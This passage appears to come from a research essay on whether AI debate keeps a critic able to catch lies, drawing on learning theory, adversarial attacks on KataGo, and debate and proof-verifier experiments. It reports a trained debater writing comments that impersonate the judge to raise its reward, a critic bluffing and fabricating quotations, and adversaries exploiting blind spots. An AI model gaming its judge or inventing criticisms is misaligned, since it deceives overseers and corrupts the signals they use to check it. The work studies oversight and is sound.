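If a program can do Bob's job, the protocol may not need two AI systems, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate*. They also argue that debate requires too much, since it needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. In their protocol, a single system has to convince the judge. They assume that its computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments in it are wrong. The judge can then check judgments at random, and the number needed is roughly one divided by that fraction.

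In the example with the papers, up to 16 of Alice's 99 marks can change without changing the result. A false result needs at least 17 wrong marks, so a random check finds one at least 17% of the time. Li and colleagues' weights raise this to 26% because they skip the papers that Alice marked as not supporting her claim. Li and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense is a special case of low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues' method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas the debate protocol lets Alice split up claims as she goes.

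Random checks also work only if Alice can't adjust her answers to them. The judge can ask a person whether her answer to some question is right, but may need a lot of work to tell whether it was the right question to ask, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues therefore have the system begin by sending checksums, short codes calculated from all its questions and answers. These commit the system to its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check.

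Chen and colleagues think that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. These methods protect against occasional misjudgments, but not against an argument whose conclusion depends on every step. They cite a proof that no protocol with a single system can work for every computation that relies on outside judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being correct, the judge has to check all of them.

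Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, could handle mathematical subclaims, and prover-estimator debate could handle claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Laws and contracts, the main example in the paper on doubly-efficient debate, fit neither category. According to that paper, misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A proof checker can't determine how a court will interpret a clause, and a check of a few random clauses will probably miss the one with the misplaced comma, so the judge still needs a Bob who can find it.

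## Whether learners find out how to play in situations they seldom reach

Economists have long studied whether people who play a game many times learn what to do in positions they almost never reach. Their theorems show how much experimenting it takes to make an unused threat credible. These results apply only partly to debate, because the players in them usually have to find out what someone else would do, whereas Bob mostly has to keep a skill.

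### Beliefs that nobody tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes where players can end up if they learn only from what happens in play. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong everywhere else. Since nothing that happens contradicts the wrong beliefs, the players can repeat the game indefinitely without noticing the errors.

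Suppose honest work lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1, and Bob can check whether an answer is true without lowering his own payoff. Alice believes that Bob challenges every lie, so she expects −1 from lying and tells the truth, which gives her 0.9. In fact, Bob accepts every answer. Alice correctly believes that he accepts true answers, but she never sees how he responds to lies. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because she would get 1 by lying, as she would learn if she lied once.

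Until she tries one, the debates look the same as debates with a vigilant Bob. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) report a general version of this in their review *Learning and Equilibrium*. They state that in a two-player game where everyone in the same role has the same beliefs, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. This can fail with more players, and the exact conditions are subtle. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to a theorem about them from the 1993 paper.

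Dubey and Haimanko (2004), in *Learning with perfect information*, modelled players who always make the move that currently looks best and found that they settle into a self-confirming equilibrium. These players may still hold false beliefs about positions they don't reach. To correct such a belief, someone has to experiment by making a move that doesn't look best to see what happens.

### Why people might believe in the river but not the lightning

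In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), Fudenberg and Levine ask how much rational people would experiment. They start with a law of Hammurabi under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, his accuser was put to death. The law seems to rely on a belief that guilty people are more likely to drown. If people would believe that, a ruler could apparently have told them that lightning strikes criminals and saved the expense of witnesses and judges.

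They argue that the belief about lightning wouldn't last. Patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, since they could use what they learned for the rest of their lives. They would find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else.

The river law becomes a game between a suspect and an accuser. If the suspect commits no crime, both get 0 and the accuser never moves. After a crime, the accuser can name the criminal or falsely accuse an innocent person. The person he names goes into the river, and if that person survives, the accuser dies. Suppose a crime is worth 2 to the suspect, a false accusation is worth 1 to the accuser, death subtracts 10 from a player's payoff, and half of those who go into the river drown, guilty or not.

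An accuser who names the criminal gets −5 on average, because he dies half the time. A false accusation would give him 1 − 5 = −4, so he should lie. But if he holds the superstition that innocent people never drown, he expects 1 − 10 = −9 from lying and names the criminal. A suspect who expects to be named would get 2 − 5 = −3 on average from a crime, so the superstition deters him from committing it.

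An accuser could test the belief with one false accusation. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that innocent people drown as often as guilty ones, and that one test would settle the question. He loses 3.5 on average by running the test, because he has a 90% chance of losing 4 and a 10% chance of gaining 1. If the belief is false, he gains 1 from every later crime he witnesses. Suppose he values each period at 99% of the one before. If he witnesses a crime in every period, the chance of this gain is worth about 9.9 to him, so he should run the test. If he witnesses a crime once in a hundred periods, it is worth about 0.1, so he shouldn't.

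Accusers tell the truth, which keeps crime rare, so accusers don't find out that they would gain by lying. Suspects can experiment whenever they like, but they learn only, and correctly, that accusers tell the truth.

Fudenberg and Levine also consider a version without the river, in which a truthful accusation always leads to punishment and the accuser risks nothing. Deterrence fails because the accuser can tell without experience that lying is better. His move ends the game, and he knows that lying gives him a payoff of 1 and telling the truth gives him 0.

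### One step off the path, or two

A position is one step off the path if a single deviation leads to it. In the river game, the accuser's choice after a crime is one step off the path, and the fate of an innocent person in the river is two steps off. *Superstition and Rational Learning* defines a subgame-confirmed equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which play is self-confirming in every subgame that starts one step off the path. Players must be right about what follows one deviation but can be wrong about what follows two, whereas subgame perfection requires them to be right everywhere.

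A three-player game shows the difference. The players move in order, and each can either drop, which ends the game, or pass to the next player.

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 drops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 drops | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Player 3 gets 2 by passing and 1 by dropping, so she passes. Player 2 should therefore pass, and so should player 1. Everyone passes in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

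Now suppose player 2 wrongly believes that player 3 would drop. He expects 0 from passing and 1 from dropping, so he drops. Player 1 then gets 0 by passing, so she drops at the start, and the three players collect a total of 1 instead of 6. This is a subgame-confirmed equilibrium. If player 1 occasionally passes to check what player 2 does, she will find that he drops, as she expected. Player 2 could discover his mistake only by passing, and he gets to move only when player 1 experiments.

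In their review, Fudenberg and Levine calculate how quickly experiments become rare. Suppose that in game number *t* each player experiments with probability 1/*t* if they get to move. Over a million games, player 1 passes about 14 times on average, and this number grows without limit as more games are played. Player 2 passes only when both players experiment, which has probability 1/*t*². Over infinitely many games, player 2 passes about 1.6 times on average, including the first game, in which both players are certain to experiment.

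The main theorem in *Superstition and Rational Learning* shows that rational learning doesn't have to do any better. Its players start out certain of nothing, live for many periods, meet random opponents, observe only their own games and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Fudenberg and Levine use "patiently stable" for the steady states that result when lives become very long and then players become very patient. Every patiently stable state is a Nash equilibrium, so beliefs like the one about lightning can't persist. But a subgame-confirmed equilibrium can have the same path of play as a patiently stable state, as in the river game and the three-player game.

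The theorem assumes that everyone sees every move, each player moves at most once on any path, no player can get the same payoff from two different moves at the same position, and only chance randomises. It shows only that the superstition can survive under some starting beliefs, and the proof uses beliefs that already strongly favour it.

Mistakes or accidents can also end a superstition. If they made every position come up in a fixed share of games, play would have to become subgame perfect. Fudenberg and Levine show that a small enough amount of extra crime doesn't have this effect, because it doesn't give accusers enough reason to experiment.

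### Applying the theorem to debate

The simplest debate ends after Bob accepts or challenges. The theory is more encouraging here than for the river game, because when a game has at most two moves and meets the conditions above, patient learners end up on exactly the subgame-perfect paths. Without payoff deductions for effort, the debate game doesn't meet those conditions, since Alice can get +1 from the truth and +1 from an accepted lie. It meets them if Alice's payoff includes a deduction for honest work, Bob can see lies without effort, and his payoff includes a small deduction for challenging. Patient learning then leads to an honest Alice and a Bob who would challenge her if she lied.

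But that conclusion assumes that the players know the payoff at every end point. Bob's challenge is his last move, so under this assumption he knows it would win, just as the accuser in the game without a river knows that lying would give a higher payoff. If Bob has forgotten how to find the flaw, he doesn't know this, and the theorem doesn't apply.

In a longer debate, false beliefs can persist at more points. Suppose that after Bob challenges a lie, Alice can either concede or defend it. She plans to concede because she believes he would refute any defence, though in fact he couldn't answer a good one. Bob's threat works as long as Alice believes this, because he does challenge lies and win. It would fail if she defended the lie well.

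The theorem doesn't cover this debate because Alice moves twice, which may help her correct mistaken beliefs about Bob. Fudenberg and Levine restrict the river game to accusers who have no control over crime. This rules out cases like the doctor who murders his wife and blames a one-armed man, because he could arrange as many experiments as he liked. Like the doctor, Alice can experiment whenever she wants, by lying and then defending the lie. Bob can't challenge a lie until she tells one, just as the ordinary accuser has to wait for a crime. We should therefore expect Bob's mistakes about lies to last longer than Alice's mistakes about Bob, so a patient Alice would find the weakness in his defences before he does.

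Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that only subgame-confirmed equilibria are patiently stable in a wider class of games, but they doubt that all subgame-confirmed equilibria are patiently stable. A two-player debate where both debaters see every move should fall in this class, so there is no theorem yet on which threats in a recursive debate would survive patient learning.

Bob also gathers experience differently from the accusers in the model. Each accuser learns only from his own life, whereas one network plays Bob in every debate and learns from all of them. If there were a hundred lies in a million debates, a hundred different accusers would each encounter one, while Bob's network would learn from all hundred. But the accuser considers what he would learn from a test, while ordinary self-play samples Bob's moves from his current strategy. If that strategy almost never challenges, Bob won't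 try a challenge more often just because the result would be useful.

### When unused threats drift

Players who hold no beliefs can also fail to learn subgame-perfect play. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated the ultimatum game in *Learning To Be Imperfect*. In this game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts even the smallest offer, so the proposer offers the minimum. In experiments with people, the most common offer was half.

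In the simulation, the sum is 40 units and the lowest possible offer is 1. There is a large population of proposers, each with a fixed offer, and one of responders, each with a minimum they will accept. Strategies that earn more than average spread. Gale and colleagues add noise by letting a small share of each population pick up a strategy at random, as if these players had confused the ultimatum game with another one. When both populations start with every strategy equally common, the offer that wins out depends on which population is noisier:

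| Responders' noise compared with proposers' noise | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth | 1 |

An offer of 9 survives because enough responders would refuse less. Refusing a low offer costs a responder money, so strategies that refuse tend to die out. But selection against them is proportional to how often proposers make low offers, so it almost disappears once nearly everyone offers 9. Random strategies then replenish the refusers faster than selection removes them. The final offer depends mainly on the ratio between the two noise levels, so reducing both by the same factor doesn't restore subgame perfection.

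Gale and colleagues derived the exact condition for high offers to survive in a simplified game with only a high offer and a low one. The high offer gives each player 2. The low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. Proposers prefer the high offer as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept the low one. When noise is small, high offers can survive if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because people pay less attention when little is at stake. When they made noise depend on the stakes in the full game, the final offer was 9 in all sixteen settings they tried.

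Stopping a run early can also change the result, because some runs that end at the subgame-perfect offer of 1 first settle at 9 for a while. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, looked at experiments with people in three games that have similar perfect equilibria. Behaviour approached the equilibrium with experience in only two.

In the ultimatum game, drift preserves a threat that responders wouldn't want to carry out. In debate, drift could destroy one that Bob would want to carry out. Let *p* be the rate at which Alice lies, *q* the rate at which Bob challenges lies, and *n* the rate of noise, and let *b* be the rate at which a Bob acting purely on noise would challenge. In the same kind of model, *q* changes at the rate

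2*p* × *q*(1 − *q*) + *n*(*b* − *q*).

The first term is the pressure from winning, and the second is the drift. Suppose Alice lies once in 10,000 debates and *n* is 0.001. If the noise makes Bob challenge half the time, *q* settles at about 55%, still enough to deter her. If the noise makes him accept, *q* falls to zero, because the drift is stronger than the pressure whenever *p* is less than *n*/2.

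Alice would then start lying if honest work cost her anything. With a cost of 0.1 and no noise in her own play, play settles where Bob challenges 5% of lies and Alice lies in about one debate in 1,900. The noise in Bob's play has roughly the same effect as the cost of checking in the earlier game, even though checking here is free. The direction Bob's habits drift when lies are rare therefore matters most, and a Bob who has seen almost only true answers will probably drift toward accepting.

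### Learning rules that do reach subgame perfection

Some simple learning rules avoid these traps. In *Learning to Play Games in Extensive Form by Valuation*, Jehiel and Samet (2000) give each player a value for every move at every position. The player makes the move with the highest value and, after each game, updates the values of the moves they made. A player doesn't need a model of the opponent or advance knowledge of the rules.

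Their first rule is for games that a player can only win or lose. The value of a move is the result of the last game in which the player made it, and the player breaks ties at random. If the player has a strategy that guarantees a win, then from some point on they win every game, against any opponents. In debate, Alice has such a strategy if she can defend every true answer, so this rule would eventually lead her to win every game.

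But it may not lead her to be honest. In Jehiel and Samet's example, the player can choose a move that always wins or one that wins only if the opponent responds badly. If the opponent always responds badly, there is a 50% chance that the player makes the risky move forever. Lying is the same kind of risky move for Alice if Bob is passive.

Their second rule gives each move the average payoff it has earned and adds a small, fixed chance of choosing a random move at every position. Every position then comes up in a fixed share of games. If all players follow this rule, the chance of a random move is small enough, and the game has only one perfect equilibrium, then from some point on they play that equilibrium at every position, apart from their random moves. With a 1% chance at each move, a position that takes three random moves to reach comes up at most once in a million games.

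In *A reinforcement learning process in extensive form games* (Laslier and Walliser, 2005), players choose each move with a probability proportional to the total payoff they have earned from it. Play converges with probability one to the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The rule itself makes players explore, because a neglected move keeps its old total and its probability falls too slowly for the player to abandon it for good.

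Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, objects to a fixed rate of exploration because a player should make fewer random moves in the millionth game than in the first few. In one of Pak's rules, each move at each position has a stack of cards. The stack starts with a wild card, which stands for a random value, and each time the player makes the move, they add a card with the payoff. To choose a move, the player draws one card from the stack of each available move and makes the move with the highest value. After *m* tries of a move, the chance of drawing its wild card is 1/(*m* + 1). Pak proves that players try every move infinitely often, while the probability that they follow a subgame-perfect path approaches one, both in the whole game and in every subgame.

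How much Pak's learners explore depends on how often they have tried a move, not on how many games have been played. If Alice lies for the first time after a million honest debates, Bob is as likely to try a challenge as he was at the start. In a simulation of 1,000 random three-player games, Pak found that learners who never explored started well and then got stuck on inferior moves.

| Learning rule | How players explore | What the theorem guarantees | Main condition |
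|---|---|---|---|
| Jehiel and Samet, last result | Only by breaking ties at random | A player who can force a win eventually always wins | Win or lose only |
| Jehiel and Samet, average payoff | Fixed small chance at every move | Near-perfect play at every position | One perfect equilibrium |
| Laslier and Walliser | In proportion to past payoffs | Convergence to subgame-perfect play | One subgame-perfect equilibrium |
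| Pak | Random errors that shrink with each try | The chance of subgame-perfect play approaches one in every subgame | A tie for one player is a tie for all |

When Alice is honest, Bob loses whichever claim he disputes, so a debate with only wins and losses usually has many perfect equilibria, and then it fails the conditions in the last column for the second and third rows. Pak's theorem covers games of wins, losses and draws, so it is the best theoretical support for the hope that self-play could keep an unused challenge credible. It no longer covers debate if payoffs also depend on effort in a way that makes two outcomes differ for one player but not for the other.

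Pak's result is also about the long run. If half of all wild cards are attractive enough to choose, the number of times a player tries a losing move grows roughly with the square root of the number of opportunities. In a million debates, Alice would tell a particular losing lie about 1,000 times. A position that also requires a mistake from Bob would come up about 32 times, and one that requires a further mistake about 6 times. The theorem would still hold, but training might end before the players learn what to do in such rare positions.

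### Learning a skill instead of a fact

These rules keep a separate record for every position, as does most of the theory. Jehiel and Samet point out that this is unrealistic for large games. In chess, almost every position after the first few moves has occurred only once in recorded history. They suggest grouping similar moves, so that experience with one changes the value of the others, but they leave that to later work. A debate in ordinary language would need such grouping even more than chess, because two debates rarely contain exactly the same words.

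A player who keeps a separate record for each position never forgets. In Pak's model, the distribution of a move's value changes only when the player makes that move, and Jehiel and Samet's players revise only the moves they have just made. Under either rule, if Bob learned to challenge a certain lie early in training, he would still know how after any number of honest debates. A neural network uses the same weights at every position, so it can lose that skill during honest debates or carry it over to new lies. The convergence theorems don't account for either effect.

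Learning to find the flaw in an argument can also take far more experience than correcting a superstition. An accuser who sees one innocent person drown knows that the river can kill the innocent, and player 2 needs to see player 3 pass only a few times to learn that passing gives a higher payoff. Bob can know that Alice has lied and that a correct challenge would win, and still need thousands of examples before he can find the false subclaim. A few experiments far off the path of play would teach him very little about how to read an argument.

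## What trained systems do in situations their training seldom reached

Bob can be ready for a kind of lie he has rarely met only if his skill carries over from other debates. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained opponents to lead a very strong program into positions it had rarely seen and counted how often it lost. Experiments with debaters and with critics of mathematical proofs are closer to Bob's job, but the challengers in them usually had plenty of real errors to practise on.

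### A Go program that doesn't see a capture coming

KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go better than any human on even terms. It learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

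Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to find weaknesses in a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not read its weights. It started out playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

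Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

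With 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost 72% of 50 games, and a single move at that setting takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs, but its odd moves take KataGo off the path of play. Two copies of KataGo rarely fight over a ring, so self-play had hardly tested the program's replies there. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until the adversary did. A Go expert on the team then learned the attack from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

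Irving and colleagues were optimistic about debate mainly because of what self-play had achieved in games like Go. KataGo shows that self-play can produce a superhuman Go player that still replies terribly in positions that both copies of the program avoid.

### Why skill at ordinary Go did not carry over

Fights between large groups of stones vary enormously in the size of each group, the number of empty points it touches, its links to other stones and much else. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments with the same weakness, said that self-play explores the ordinary kinds fairly well. Rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over enough. This leaves many separate flaws, some in positions that people find simple. An adversary that finds one of these flaws has little reason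 to look for the others.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that a network could judge whether a group is safe by passing counts of its empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so it is not surprising that training didn't produce a more complicated method that also works for rings.

Bob could also learn a shortcut, such as picking out only blatant errors. This shortcut would fail only on lies that look sound, and he may see too few of those to learn anything better.

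A trained system can also apply a habit where it no longer works. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes a trained adversary that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents it. This adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that searched 512 visits per move. According to KataGo's developer, the same shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, where it is harmless because the rule doesn't matter. The network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the developer changed the superko rule, so it had probably learned that the shape is safe without learning the exception. Bob could make the same mistake after seeing a certain kind of subclaim turn out true thousands of times.

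After KataGo began to train on rings, it improved first in positions close to the final capture. KataGo's developer, lightvector, expected the learning to need more rounds of training to "propagate backward" to earlier positions, according to *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread about a human who used the attack. Until then, an attacker could win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance. Something similar should happen in a recursive debate, where Bob would have to learn the rarely reached last rounds first.

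### What practice against known attacks achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary, which had beaten the 2022 network almost every time, won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

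Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. In the first, iterated adversarial training, the defender and the adversary took turns improving for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. After each round, it typically won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just practised against. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

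They then trained new adversaries against each defended system. The table gives the results for ring attacks, with the earlier ones for comparison. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Network under attack | What its training included | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ordinary self-play | 4,096 | 97% |
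| KataGo, 2022 | Ordinary self-play | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some games started from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More games started from ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More games started from ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | 18% of games against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
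| Vision transformer | Ordinary self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so small differences between rows mean little. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, an adversary that had never trained against earlier stages of the iterated defender won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

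Too little practice doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Starting one game in 1,250 from a ring position was enough to stop a particular attack, but playing 18% of games against an adversary was not enough to stop the next one. Tseng and colleagues found that the variants differ mostly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. People see only subtle differences and find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks' defences did not carry over smoothly from one to another. This makes it unlikely that Bob will generalise well from a few examples to similar ones. He will probably learn to catch the lies he practises on, but may still miss ones that look nearly identical to us.

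Each defender could still beat the adversaries from all previous rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from those rounds, so the result doesn't show whether a network keeps a skill when it gets no more examples of it.

They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only meets opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning has little reason to explore. They reached this view partly by elimination, after finding the same problem in a different architecture. They had no comparably strong program trained without self-play, so the weakness could instead come from a general limit of deep learning.

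In debate, an experimenter training Alice as an adversary against a frozen Bob would have to reward her only for winning with a false answer, because an honest Alice already wins against a passive Bob.

*Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo networks based on transformers came out in summer 2026, after these experiments. The win rates in the table are all for networks from 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the new ones. The result for the vision transformer is a reason to doubt that changing the architecture solves the problem by itself.

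A human also beat KataGo in a July 2026 match, but the result has little to do with rare positions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one, as 이 reported in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026). According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by protecting his handicap lead.

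### Debaters that did not learn the game

Guan and Hou ran the first complete training of prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular option was correct. The option was either the model's own guess or a random pick, so false claims should have been common.

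Alice and Bob started as copies of the same Llama model with a billion parameters, then trained with separate weights. In each of up to 100 iterations, they held three debates on every claim in a batch. Bob updated every time to reduce his Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The truth labels came from a majority vote over repeated checks by larger commercial models.

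Guan and Hou updated Alice only once every five iterations. They used GRPO with a penalty for moving away from Alice's starting behaviour, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every output.

Neither debater improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her KL divergence stayed almost flat. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters had rewards near zero and equally unstable Brier scores. In a sample debate from the 3-billion model, Bob gave every subclaim a probability near 50% although he could see the passage, and Alice's later subclaims had little to do with her earlier ones.

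Alice's flat KL divergence means that she hardly changed, and Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen Alice would probably have behaved about the same. She was updated once every five iterations, so 100 iterations gave her only 20 updates. Guan and Hou describe the outcome as convergence to degenerate strategies, but the simpler interpretation is that Alice didn't learn the game. That is weaker evidence against debate than if a trained pair had settled on dishonest play.

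They argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but the limitations they list make this hard to establish. The models were small, the debate trees were shallow, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed four days for 120 iterations. The checks at the end of each debate were noisy, and the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Lechner and colleagues show in theory that noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of learning through debate, so noise alone might explain much of the failure.

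The guarantee from Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers only training that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium, so Guan and Hou's runs don't refute the theory. Alice's payoff in these runs was poor, so a developer would at least have noticed the failure. The runs are evidence that standard methods may not converge, but they provide little evidence about how Bob behaves if he learns to catch lies and then stops encountering them. Guan and Hou didn't measure whether Bob caught hidden flaws, and they recommend building tests for that only once training is stable.

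### Debaters with plenty of errors to find

Earlier experiments gave debaters more practice at opposing falsehoods than Bob would get from an honest Alice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael made their judge more accurate by training debaters to argue assigned sides, which shows that a model can learn to argue usefully against a falsehood when every debate contains one.

Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her own answers to hard mathematics problems. Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with Bob criticising her, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when a program checked her answers directly. Bob mattered more later in training. Without him, Alice learned to write comments in her answers that impersonated the judge, and her accuracy fell while her reward rose. These comments appeared in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%.

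With Bob in the game, Alice's late answers didn't show these tricks, and the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tricks remained absent for the rest of training, which supports the view that self-play can sustain deterrence without special help. But Alice still made enough mistakes to keep Bob in practice, and Kenton and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the judge held up.

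When they matched versions of the two debaters from nearby points in training, Bob seemed to improve for only about the first 25% of training, and Alice for about the first 40%. To see whether Bob could do better, they trained him separately on fixed solutions with the right verdicts available. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong, but made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A credible challenge takes both skills, and in this experiment convincing the judge was harder to learn.

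The judge also affects what Bob learns from plentiful practice. With the standard judge, he mostly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the problem. With a judge limited to short answers and no private reasoning, he bluffed, made up quotations from her solution, and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. His valid criticisms in those runs were mostly about copying mistakes.

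Kenton and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, where Alice became more accurate and Bob won over the judge with spurious criticisms. The starting model had already nearly mastered the problems, and Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to weaken it. Bob's turn to bad arguments when there were fewer real errors to find is at least suggestive, though the judge may be the better explanation.

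When Kenton and colleagues replaced Bob with a frozen model that didn't train alongside Alice, their preliminary result was no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the two must train together. The frozen model could already find mistakes in general, but that skill didn't carry over well enough to keep up with an opponent that was learning to fool the judge. Bob would be in the same position if he stopped learning while Alice continued.

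### Critics of mathematical proofs

Learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach a model to find flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained only on whether their final answers are right often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious errors. They also found that a model asked to write a proof and then assess it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. Irving and colleagues expected a Bob with Alice's weights to know whatever she knows. He may, but something still has to make him use that knowledge to look for flaws.

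So they trained a verifier. An earlier model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503 competition problems. It hadn't been trained specifically to prove theorems and tended to write short proofs with many errors. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 0 to those that were fundamentally flawed, 0.5 to those that were sound with minor errors, and 1 to those that were complete. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

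If a proof deserves 0, this reward gives the verifier full marks for saying 0 even when the flaw it describes doesn't exist. To correct this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at scoring proofs stayed the same.

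A second model, the generator, was then trained to write proofs that the verifier scored highly and to assess its own proofs. The proof's score counted for 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy and honesty of the assessment for the other 0.24. If its proof was worthless, the generator could earn up to 0.24 by admitting this and nothing by claiming success. Alice has no such incentive in zero-sum debate, where she can only lose by pointing out her own error.

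As the generator improved, flaws in its proofs became harder to find, and Shao and colleagues used its new proofs to retrain the verifier. They labelled a proof by running the verifier on it many times and asking the meta-verifier to confirm any problems. If enough runs found a confirmed flaw, the proof got the corresponding low score. If none did, it counted as correct. They sent uncertain cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

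Running a verifier repeatedly can catch flaws that it detects only sometimes. If it detects a flaw 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of detecting it at least once in 64 tries. But if it never detects the flaw, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Training also favours proofs whose flaws the verifier misses, because the generator's reward comes from the verifier. These blind spots could therefore grow while every internal measure looked good.

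The finished system shows no sign that this happened on a large scale. Mathematicians who graded its proofs found that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a critic can remain useful as the prover improves, if developers keep supplying it with harder flawed proofs. The results don't show how much the verifier improved from round to round. The supply of flawed proofs also depended on the generator still failing often, whereas Alice produces few flaws once she becomes honest.

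### Deliberate lies

Most of the falsehoods in these experiments were mistakes, assigned positions, or claims that happened to please a judge. Someone who lies on purpose knows which claim is false and can choose both the question and where to hide the false claim.

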